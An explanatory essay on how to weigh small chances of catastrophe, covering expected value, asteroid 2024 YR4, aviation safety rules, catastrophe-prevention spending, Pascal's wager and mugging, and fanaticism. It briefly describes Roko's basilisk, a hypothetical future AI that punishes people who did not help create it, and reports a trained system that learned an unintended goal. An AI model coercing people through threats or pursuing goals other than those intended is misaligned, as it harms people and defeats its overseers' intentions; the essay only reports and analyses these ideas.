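# Should a small chance of catastrophe change behaviour? Targeted punishments and untargeted dangers

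## Expected value and the two kinds of danger

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcomes are uncertain. One of its older problems concerns harms that are very bad but very unlikely. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and governments pay for flood defences they hope never to need. Yet few people would hand their savings to a stranger who threatened them with an enormous, barely believable punishment, even if they could not rule the threat out. Philosophers disagree about whether these two reactions are consistent and, if so, why.

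Two people might both say that they face "a 1% chance of something terrible". One owns a house near a river in the United States, in an area covered by the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) flood maps. FEMA's *Zone A* entry gives such places a 1% chance of flooding in any one year, or 26% over a 30-year mortgage. The other person has heard about a powerful being who supposedly punishes everyone who disobeys it. There are no maps or records of this being. After some thought, this person gives the story a 1% chance of being true and wonders whether to obey.

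Few people find the homeowner's position puzzling. According to FloodSmart's *What are Flood Zones and Maps?*, owners in high-risk zones must buy flood cover if they have a government-backed mortgage and their community takes part in the US flood insurance programme. The person worried about the being could argue that the chance is 1% in both cases, so what is prudent for the homeowner must be prudent here too. Testing that argument requires a way of comparing risky acts.

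### Credence, utility and expected value

The usual way to weigh a small chance of catastrophe is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals, calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the rational choice of means to one's ends. It is a theory of how people should choose, so the fact that they often choose differently does not settle whether they should do so.

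The theory needs two kinds of number. The first is a probability, which decision theorists often understand as a credence, or how confident a person is in a claim given what they know. On that reading, both of the 1% figures above are credences. The homeowner's is based on long experience of rivers and the other is based on very little, but both enter the calculation as 0.01.

The second number is a utility, which measures how good or bad an outcome is rather than how much money it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, repeats Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example, in which a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000 but a pauper cannot, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has plenty. The theory applies equally to unselfish preferences, such as those of a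 parent who would rather die than lose a child.

Suppose a flood would reduce the homeowner's utility by 10,000 units, and installing a barrier would reduce it by 60 units but keep the water out completely.

| Act | Flood (credence 1%) | No flood (credence 99%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the barrier | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Do nothing | −10,000 | 0 | −100 |

Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, sum up the arithmetic as "multiply down, add across". One multiplies each entry by the probability at the head of its column, then adds up the row. The total is the act's expected value (or expected utility, when a writer wants to stress that the values are utilities). Building the barrier has an expected value of −60 and doing nothing −100, so the homeowner should build, although the barrier probably won't be needed that year.

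The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford entry shows this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. If being dry but encumbered is worth 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry and unencumbered 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, by 5 to 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, leaving it at home is better by 4.4 to 4, though the outcomes rank in the same order. Knowing that an outcome is terrible is therefore very little help in deciding what to do without knowing how terrible it is compared with the burden of avoiding it.

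### What counts is the difference an act makes

The barrier worked perfectly, and most precautions do not. A more general rule needs two probabilities. Call the probability of the loss *p*₀ if one does nothing and *p*₁ if one acts. Let *L* be the size of the loss and *c* the cost of acting, both in units of utility. Then:

- doing nothing has an expected value of −*p*₀ × *L*
- acting has an expected value of −*c* − *p*₁ × *L*

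Acting is better when its expected value is the higher of the two, and rearranging gives

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*.

The quantity in brackets is the probability difference, or how much the act changes the chance of the harm. With a loss of 10,000 and a risk of 1%, a precaution that removes the risk is worth up to 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. A precaution that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.99% is worth 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1. The first precaution is worth a hundred times as much as the second, even though the danger is equally probable in both cases.

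The answer is the same when the starting risk is far higher. Cutting a 50% chance of the same loss to 49.99% is again worth 1. An act that leaves the probability unchanged is worth nothing, and if an act raises the probability from 1% to 1.5%, avoiding it is worth up to 50. That last case matters for threats because obeying one punisher could in principle annoy another.

Weather forecasters use a simpler version of the rule, in which protection removes the loss entirely, so *p*₁ is zero. Acting is then worthwhile whenever the probability of the event is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives this for someone who has no useful forecast and must either always protect or never protect. Grumm, who works for the US National Weather Service, describes a case from Pennsylvania in December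 2008 in *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities*. Three to five inches of overnight snow would have forced an institution to close, at a cost of more than $1 million. Having crews ready cost $3,000 to $4,000 in overtime, which was worth paying at any probability above about 0.4%. The chance of more than three inches was roughly 40% if everything fell as snow. About one inch fell. The forecaster felt he had failed, but Grumm judged it a good forecast, given how much the client could have lost and how little the crews cost.

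Elections are a familiar case of a high probability and a tiny difference. A voter may think a bad government has a 50% chance of winning, but a single ballot barely changes that chance. In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant replies that each vote also changes the totals, which influence policy a little, so a vote has a very small effect on a very large outcome. The rule allows for this, because if the loss were a billion units, changing its probability by one in ten million would still be worth 100 units. But the voter cannot multiply the billion by the 50% chance that the bad government wins.

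The same mistake is easy to make about the punishing being. The formula uses the difference between the probability of punishment if one disobeys and the probability if one obeys. A 1% credence that the story is true equals that difference only if obedience would make one safe and disobedience would bring certain punishment if the story is true.

Decision theorists disagree about what "the probability if one acts" means. On the evidential reading, it is the probability of the outcome given the news that one has acted. Causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor who is right 90% of the time offers a player two boxes. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. On the evidential reading, the player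 should take only the closed box, since people who do so usually find the million. On the causal reading, the player should take both, because the choice cannot change what is in the closed box and the open box adds $1,000 either way. The two readings give the same answer about the flood barrier, because building it is no evidence about how high the river will rise. They can give different answers when the danger comes from an agent who predicts what people will do.

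### Untargeted and targeted risks

An untargeted risk is a danger, such as an earthquake, that occurs regardless of who the victim is or how they behaved. Precautions still matter, since a reinforced house is more likely to stay up, but they do not affect whether an earthquake happens.

Mass phishing, in which criminals send the same fraudulent email to huge numbers of people, is also untargeted, even though people are behind it. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines an un-targeted attack as one in which the attackers go after as many devices, services or users as they can and do not care who the victims are.

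A targeted risk is a harm that an agent would inflict on people because of who they are or what they did. In spear-phishing, for example, a criminal picks a particular person, perhaps a company's system administrator, and tailors the email to them. A parking fine is also targeted, because drivers get it for not paying.

A danger is not improbable or safe to ignore just because it is targeted. A driver who thinks that not paying for parking carries a 30% chance of a $60 fine, and that paying removes the risk, has reason to pay up to $18, the expected fine. The NCSC advises every organisation online to assume that untargeted attacks will hit it. It advises organisations that may be targeted to build deeper defences as well, since a tailored attack often does more damage.

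The two kinds of danger do differ in where their probabilities come from, because an attacker, unlike an earthquake or a tornado, can respond to a forecast. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, ask what happens when an attacker can learn about the defender's risk assessment. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, avoid the bottom two as too unlikely to work, and choose the one in the middle. The ranking would then be wrong because the attacker knew it. If the attacker instead trusts the experts and tries whatever they put first, even a random ranking will come true.

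This can change the best defence as well as the estimate. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares how to divide a limited budget between sites that face a risk from chance and sites that face a risk from an adversary. In its model, the defender does best against chance by concentrating the money on priority sites where it has the most effect, and against an adversary by spreading it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. This distinction is not quite the same as the one between untargeted and targeted risks, since mass phishing has an adversary but no chosen victim. But every targeted risk, as defined here, involves an agent, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ both depend on what that agent wants, knows and would actually do.

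### How small is small?

People use "a small chance" for probabilities that differ by factors of millions. The table separates three of them. Its last column shows the most it is worth paying to remove the risk completely, assuming a loss of 10,000 in each case.

| Probability | A familiar event about this likely | Heads in a row with a fair coin | Worth of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A flood this year in a Zone A home, or guessing the last two digits of a stranger's phone number | 6 or 7 | 100 |
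| One in a million | Guessing a random six-digit login code at the first try | 20 | 0.01 |
| One in ten billion | Guessing ten random digits at the first try | 33 | 0.000001 |

Each row is ten thousand times less likely than the row above it. One in ten billion is slightly less than the chance of picking one particular person at random from everyone now alive. Giving up 1 unit to remove a one-in-a-million risk is worthwhile if the loss would be more than a million units, but for a one-in-ten-billion risk the loss would have to be more than ten billion, even though both chances may feel like "practically never".

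Risk also accumulates over time. The homeowner's 1% yearly risk becomes 26% over thirty years, which most people would no longer call small. A yearly risk of one in a million comes to about 0.003% over the same period.

This arithmetic is uncontroversial for floods. People dispute it when the probabilities are very small, the stakes are very large, or the harm is a punishment that someone has only imagined.

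The view closest to ordinary insurance is that a 1% chance of disaster is usually worth acting on, because precautions often take little money or effort and reduce the risk by a useful amount. Defenders of fanaticism go much further, holding that no probability is too small to count if the stakes are high enough. Pascal's wager applies this reasoning to God, arguing for commitment on any positive chance of an infinite reward. In Pascal's mugging, it is applied to a stranger who makes an incredible promise or threat. Others would treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, which is called Nicolausian discounting. Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future AI might punish people who knew it was possible and did not help to create it, which would give them a reason to help.

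Some critics of that argument reply that a punishment aimed at such a specific kind of person has almost no chance of happening. Others reply that for any punisher we can imagine, we can also imagine a rival with the opposite demands, so the reasons to obey cancel out. And some would refuse threats as a policy, whatever the odds, because giving in to threats gives others a reason to make them.

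## Why a 1% chance of disaster is usually worth acting on

The best evidence that a 1% chance of disaster can be a good reason to act comes from people who deal with untargeted risks for a living. Astronomers and aviation regulators spend money guarding against disasters that will probably never happen, some of them far less likely than 1%.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. The first calculations gave it roughly a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. According to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA's planetary defence office (Borzych, 2025), observatories tracked the asteroid routinely and expected the chance to fall as usual, but it kept rising. By 27 January 2025, the three centres that calculate such orbits, one in the United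 States and two in Europe, agreed that the chance had passed 1%.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modellers, alerts the United Nations when an asteroid more than about 10 metres across has a greater than 1% chance of hitting Earth. Its notice of 29 January 2025, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032*, put the chance of an impact at 1.3%. The asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres across, and one at the larger end of that range could cause blast damage 50 km from where it struck. The places at risk lay along a line from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia. According to Borzych, IAWN had never before sent such a warning outside an exercise.

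Astronomers responded mainly by taking as many measurements as they could before about April 2025, when the asteroid would become too faint to see until 2028. At least 63 observatories and instruments published more than 500 observations. The European Space Agency asked whether NASA's Lucy spacecraft, then on its way to asteroids near Jupiter's orbit, could help. The agencies dropped the idea because it was risky and expensive, and telescopes on the ground could probably improve the estimate of the asteroid's orbit just as much within a month.

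Space agencies also have a joint group that plans missions against asteroids. Its guidelines suggest that it start planning when an object more than 50 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. The group met on 5 February and decided to wait, because better data would arrive by April or May and it would lose little time.

The probability-difference rule gives no value to an act that leaves the chance of harm unchanged. Observing the asteroid did not change its path, but it could improve a later decision. A mission to deflect the asteroid would be very expensive and, at a 1.3% chance of impact, almost certainly unnecessary. With more data, governments could pay for one only if they turned out to need it.

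The chance peaked on 18 February at 3.1% by NASA's calculation and 2.8% by ESA's. The next day, ESA halved its figure after observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile. By 24 February, IAWN put the chance at 0.004% and told the UN in its *Final Notification* (2025) that the asteroid posed no significant threat for the next century.

It is normal for an asteroid's estimated impact probability to rise and then fall sharply, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). Early measurements fit many possible orbits, and the impact probability is roughly the share of those orbits that hit Earth. Suppose 1,000 equally likely orbits fit the data and 13 of them hit, so the impact probability is 1.3%. New measurements then rule out 580 of the orbits that miss. The probability rises to 3.1%, because 13 of the remaining 420 orbits hit, although nothing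 about the asteroid has changed. If the next measurements rule out those 13, the probability drops to zero.

If 1.3% was the right figure, about 76 out of 77 such warnings should end with the asteroid missing, so this miss doesn't show that the warning was a mistake. It doesn't show that the figure was right either. The episode is better evidence of what experienced people think a 1% chance justifies, which in this case was a lot of telescope time and a warning to governments, but not yet a space mission.

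Waiting could have been harmful if the chance had kept rising. NASA engineers later worked out that a scouting mission could in theory have left in December 2025, but Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said current technology did not allow a launch that soon.

### Aircraft and one-in-a-billion failures

Aviation regulators care about probabilities much smaller than 1%. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), tells manufacturers to show that each failure that would normally destroy an airliner and kill several people has an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. No single fault may be enough to cause such a failure.

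The figure goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and the regulators estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. They later assumed that an airliner had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

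If all 100 failures were exactly at the limit, passengers on a ten-hour flight would face a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from these causes. The FAA does not treat the numbers as targets for accident rates, and a manufacturer cannot rely on them if experience shows the failure does happen.

Regulators will also require expensive measures to prevent one kind of rare accident. In 1996 vapour in a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) required airlines to protect the tanks most likely to explode, for example by pumping in nitrogen so that the vapour has too little oxygen to burn. The agency forecast that explosions would otherwise destroy four more US airliners over 35 years, and expected the rule to prevent one or two of them. Its acting head estimated the cost to the industry at about $1 billion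 (Claims Journal, 2008).

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA projected one explosion per 60 million flight hours when it first proposed the rule, while Boeing thought one per 100 million was more realistic. At the FAA's rate, a five-hour flight had about a one-in-12-million chance of an explosion. But the agency also called more explosions "virtually certain", because airliners together fly so many hours.

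It is less clear whether the rule was worth its cost. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Aviation Administration* (2008), a review by the US Congress's audit office, reports the FAA's estimate of a 23% chance that the measured benefits would exceed the costs. That alone doesn't make the rule a mistake, because a precaution can be worth its cost even if, like the homeowner's flood barrier, it probably won't be needed. The FAA estimated that losing one full large airliner would cost $1.2 billion or more. It also feared that the public would at first blame terrorists for an explosion, which could disrupt flights across the country. But the 23% figure doesn't show that the rule's benefits exceeded its costs on average, and regulators can be too cautious.

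### When a small probability is an ordinary one

People sometimes call an argument "Pascalian" when it relies on enormous stakes to make up for a tiny probability, as Pascal's wager does. Some apply the label to any small chance of catastrophe. Someone working to prevent a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening may worry that they have fallen for a version of the wager.

People routinely take sensible precautions against risks of around one in a million. Pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never experience. Engineers check the plans of buildings that would almost certainly have stood up anyway, and each check makes a collapse only slightly less likely. Nobody thinks they take these precautions because a clever argument has fooled them. A 1% chance is ten thousand times greater than one in a million, so it can hardly be too small to consider. It may still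 be too small to justify a particular expense, but that has to be calculated.

A risk also looks smaller when it is divided up, as with the homeowner's yearly and thirty-year chances of a flood. If crossing a road without looking carries an eight-in-a-million chance of serious injury, someone who did it once a day for fifty years would have about a 14% chance of being seriously injured. A person who dismissed the risk of each crossing would therefore accept a total risk that almost nobody would choose.

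This argument covers probabilities down to about one in a million, but it does not settle what to do about one in a trillion trillion. How well an estimate is supported may also matter, as well as its size. An astronomer with good measurements might sensibly act on a chance of one in a billion, while a made-up figure of one in a thousand could easily be wrong by a factor of a million.

The same reply applies to the risk of a catastrophe from AI, since many people who worry about it think the chance is 10% or more. Shulman and Thornley collect several estimates in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 10% chance that AI would permanently destroy humanity's potential over the next century. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave more than 10% by 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5%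 chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. These estimates all predate today's AI systems, and how people arrive at such numbers is a separate question. But 10% is about the chance of rolling a total of five with two dice. Someone who thinks 10% is far too high for AI disagrees about the evidence, and comparing the worry to Pascal's wager doesn't settle that disagreement.

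However, critics who make that comparison often have a different probability in mind. Some advocates of reducing extinction risk argue that it matters more than almost anything else because the future could contain an astronomical number of people. The critics doubt that such a future is at all likely, and a high risk of extinction soon makes it even less likely. Pointing out that 10% is an ordinary probability is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger to people now alive is too improbable to bother with, but not to these critics. It also doesn't show that any one person has much influence over the outcome.

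### The cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley leave the far future out of their main argument. They ask whether the US government should spend more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters if it uses the method it already applies to road safety and pollution.

The paper defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years, it uses Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, and treats the three risks as independent.

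| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe in 100 years | 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) | 17% |
| Chance in one decade | The constant rate that adds up to 17% over ten decades | 1.85% |
| An American's chance of dying in one this decade | 1.85% × 5/9, less a little for people who die of other causes first | About 1% |
| American lives saved, on average, by cutting the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
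| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today | Discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |

The fraction 5/9 is there because the world will have fewer than 9 billion people during that decade. The $7 million is what economists call the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their chance of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million is the bottom of its range.

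The proposed spending includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, and research on AI safety. Its expected cost is less than $400 billion over the decade, well below the estimated benefits of $646 billion. About $517 billion of those benefits would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions its proponents consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits would be more than twenty times the costs.

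Whether the spending is worthwhile depends mostly on how far it would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of possible worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They find this plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. On their cautious assumptions, the programme would break even at about 0.06 percentage points, or one world in 1,600. If the catastrophe risk for the decade is 1.85%, the measures need to remove only about a thirtieth of it to pay for themselves. If Ord's figures are ten times too high, the measures need to remove about a third of the risk, which is much harder to believe.

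The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it relies on the historical record and doesn't require estimating the chance of an unprecedented event. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, so the chance in a given year is about 1%. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Reducing the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, and Shulman and Thornley expect the pandemic measures to cost less than that.

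### When precautions compete

Even if each precaution on a list is worth its cost, it may not be worth taking them all. A household that spent 1% of its income guarding against each of a hundred dangers would have nothing left to live on.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows how the usual test can fail. In its simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen unless society prevents them, and each would halve future consumption, which is roughly what people have to live on. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so losing half of a small amount hurts more than losing half of a large one.

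| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Considered separately, each catastrophe is worth preventing, because society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent it and the cost is only 35%. But paying to prevent the first leaves society poorer, which makes a further sacrifice more painful. Preventing the second is then worth only 33% of what remains, which is less than it costs, so the best choice is to prevent exactly one.

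It also isn't always right to start with the catastrophe whose prevention has the highest benefit relative to its cost. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which preventing the first has by far the highest ratio of benefit to cost. If society could prevent only one, it should choose that one. But if it could prevent any number of them, the best policy would be to prevent the other two and leave the first alone.

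Other dangers can also make a precaution more valuable. Society would pay 40% of its consumption to prevent one of the two catastrophes, but only 33% if the other didn't exist. The second catastrophe could make people poorer, which gives them more reason to protect what they would have left.

These effects are large because the projects are enormous. Martin and Pindyck accept that the ordinary test works well for something like a dam that protects one valley, provided there are not too many such projects. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $40 billion a year, well under 1% of US output, so on its own it would hardly make the country poorer. The difficulty would come if dozens of other programmes of that size had equally good arguments. A 1% chance of disaster is then a reason to compare a precaution with the others, and some good precautions will not be chosen.

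### Mechanism, data and direction

In both the asteroid and fuel-tank cases, the harm comes from a known physical process, there are data on the risk, and people know that the precautions reduce it. An asteroid moves under gravity, and fuel vapour burns if there is enough oxygen and a spark. Astronomers had hundreds of measurements of 2024 YR4, and fuel-tank explosions had damaged or destroyed 18 aircraft between 1960 and the FAA's rule. Replacing oxygen in the tanks with nitrogen makes an explosion less likely, and no serious theory predicts the opposite.

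Some of the larger catastrophes meet these conditions less well. Nobody has data on a full-scale nuclear war, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about what their proposed nuclear measures would do. For AI, they can point to small examples of the process they fear. Researchers trained one system to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the system kept heading right, so it had learned a different goal from the intended one. Showing that such failures could lead to a catastrophe takes much more argument, which is one reason estimates of the risk vary so much.

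Precautions can backfire, even in aviation. Airlines had fitted Teflon sleeves to the fuel-pump wires of some Boeing aircraft to prevent sparks. In May 2006, a wing tank on a Boeing 727 with these sleeves exploded on the ground in Bangalore. The FAA said early findings suggested that the safety change had made the sleeves wear out too soon. After reports of similar wear on Boeing 737s, the agency ordered airlines to replace the sleeves with a new design.

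## The view that no probability is too small to count

Aviation regulators worry about failures that happen once in a billion flight hours. Some philosophers think this reasoning has no natural stopping point, so any chance, however small, of a large enough harm or benefit is a reason to act. The most famous argument of this type is Pascal's wager, which is about belief in God.

### Pascal's wager

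Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that people who cannot settle whether God exists should commit to God because it is the best bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, his unfinished notes contain four such arguments, and "Pascal's Wager" usually refers to the one that compares expected values.

In the table, *a*, *b* and *c* can be any finite numbers, positive or negative. Wagering for God can mean believing in God or living as a believer does.

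| Act | God exists (credence *p*) | God does not exist (credence 1 − *p*) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *a* | ∞ |
| Wager against God | *b* | *c* | Finite |

The two expected values are:

- wagering for God: (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *a*) = ∞
- wagering against God: (*p* × *b*) + ((1 − *p*) × *c*), which is finite

Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, and subtracting a finite loss does not reduce it, so the result is the same whether *p* is 50% or one in a trillion. Unlike with floods, any positive difference in probability justifies accepting any finite loss.

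Only someone who assigns God's existence a probability of exactly zero escapes the argument, because zero times infinity counts as zero in this arithmetic. Hájek and Jackson think such certainty looks dogmatic, since the evidence against God could hardly be that decisive.

### Infinite reward or infinite punishment?

The usual table for the wager has an infinite reward but no infinite punishment, although people often remember the wager as a threat of hell. Scholars disagree about whether Pascal himself had an infinite punishment in mind. He wrote that someone who wagers against God faces "misery" if God exists. Some interpreters take this to mean damnation and give it a value of minus infinity. Others point out that Pascal thought God's justice to the damned "less vast" than God's mercy to the saved, which suggests that the punishment is finite. Hájek and Jackson prefer that reading. Jackson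 and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, give unbelief a value of minus infinity but leave aside what Pascal meant.

Pascal's words fit an infinite reward better than an infinite punishment, but the argument works with either. Suppose God gives believers no special reward and punishes unbelievers infinitely. Wagering for God then has a finite expected value and wagering against God has an expected value of minus infinity, so any positive credence is again enough to make wagering for God the better choice. The same would be true of any imagined being who threatens infinite punishment and promises no reward.

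### Why a coin toss does as well as faith

A common objection to the wager is that a rival god might reward the opposite choice. Anthony Duff and Alan Hájek found a different problem, which arises even if only one god is possible. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected value of this plan is

(½ × ∞) + (½ × a finite number) = ∞.

So tossing the coin is exactly as good as wagering outright, and so is wagering only if a die lands on six or only if one's lottery ticket wins.

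The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this to a person who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger. This person might still become religious one day, and any chance of that, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value. The same holds for someone who tries hard not to believe, because they might fail. Nearly everything a person could do has the same infinite expected value, so maximising expected value no longer gives a reason to prefer wagering.

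George Schlesinger replies that we should break the tie by choosing the act with the best chance of the infinite prize. Jackson and Rogers support this kind of reply with a choice between two heavens. Both last forever and are equally pleasant, but the chance of getting in is 0.000001 for one and 0.999999 for the other, and anyone who doesn't get in is annihilated. The two options are equally good according to the wager's arithmetic, yet anyone would choose the second. The coin toss therefore seems to reveal a fault in the arithmetic, and a person who wants an infinite reward still has good reason to prefer the better chance of it.

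Pascal held that adding one to infinity changes nothing, which fits his belief that salvation is the best thing possible. But fixing the arithmetic so that a 90% chance of salvation is worth more than a 10% chance makes salvation's value behave more like an enormous ordinary number. It is then harder to see why adding to that value would change nothing. Jackson and Rogers would rather give up the claim that nothing could be better than salvation.

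Bradley Monton defends the wager without changing the arithmetic. He argues that if the coin lands tails, the person is back where they started and has the same reason to toss it again. If they keep tossing, it will eventually land heads. But this argument fails for some plans. Someone could roll a die with 4 sides, then one with 9, then 16 and so on, and wager only if one particular face comes up. Even if they rolled forever, the chance of ever wagering would be one half. Monton and Kenny Easwaran answer that an idealised person who could roll at every instant would end up wagering, though they accept that nobody could physically do this.

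Another possible repair is to make the punishment infinite. If salvation has a finite value and damnation is infinitely bad, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager has an expected value of minus infinity, while wagering outright does not. But people who decide to wager may later lose their faith. If damnation would follow, any chance of that gives wagering an expected value of minus infinity too, the same as every other option.

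### A finite prize and Pascal's mugging

One could avoid these puzzles by banning infinite utilities. Classical versions of expected utility theory do this by requiring that a small change in probability make only a small change in an option's value. Someone who prefers any chance of salvation, however small, to a dollar breaks this rule, because the gamble suddenly becomes worth less than the dollar when the chance reaches zero.

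The wager does not need an infinite reward, though. Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal only has to persuade the people who actually exist. There are finitely many of them, so one of them has the lowest positive credence in God. Suppose that credence is one in a trillion and that a religious life lowers a person's utility by 10 units. A heaven worth more than 10 trillion units would outweigh that loss. The coin-toss problem also disappears, because tossing the coin now halves the expected benefit.

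Pascal's mugging shows how far this reasoning can go. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the story and its name in 2007, and Nick Bostrom published a well-known version in 2009, which Hájek and Jackson summarise. A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley and asks for his wallet. In return he promises to use magic to give Pascal an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true, and the money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. The expected benefit of paying is

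1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 happy days.

The expected value of the mugger's offer is a hundred times what the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands the wallet over. The probability he gives to the mugger keeping his word is ten million times smaller than the one-in-a-billion figure that aviation regulators use.

Every number in the story is finite. If Pascal's credence were a million times lower, the mugger could promise a million times as much, and the expected benefit would stay the same. Some critics reply that the credence should fall as the promise grows. A mugger could also threaten 1,000 quadrillion days of misery. Paying would then save Pascal an expected 100 days, provided that it made him safe.

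By the same arithmetic, Pascal should walk up to strangers and give them his wallet, even though, unlike the mugger, they haven't asked for it. Hájek and Jackson note that any stranger has some tiny chance of being a secret magician who would reward the gift.

### Fanaticism and the devil's tickets

Defenders of fanaticism accept the general principle behind the calculation, though most people conclude that something has gone wrong. They think that for any sure good and any probability above zero, there is some finite good so large that getting it with that probability is better than the sure good.

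Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls the matching principle about harms negative fanaticism. Under this principle, for any finite loss and any probability above zero, some other finite loss is so great that it is better to accept the first loss for certain than to run that probability of the second. If this is right, no chance of catastrophe is too small to justify a large sacrifice, as long as the catastrophe is bad enough and the sacrifice removes the risk.

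Fanaticism can be hard to accept even when nobody is making suspicious promises. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000. The money would certainly save one life if the donor gave it to a malaria charity. It could instead fund research into running human minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, with perhaps a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of creating a vast number of blissful lives. Wilkinson concludes that the research is the better choice if it could create enough of these lives.

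He thinks we should not trust the feeling that this is absurd, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are clearly mistakes, but they involve probabilities that matter in everyday life. They do not show that people are also wrong to ignore a chance of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, so fanatics need a more direct argument.

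*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a person on their deathbed. God gives them a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. The person accepts, and the devil keeps making similar offers. Each new ticket is good for ten times as many years as the one before and is 0.1% less likely to work.

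| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in a billion trillion |

Every trade looks excellent, because it multiplies the expected number of years by almost ten. But after 50,000 trades the person has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

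One response is to accept that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism. Another is to refuse one of the trades, which they call timidity. A timid person must accept that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. The only other response is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

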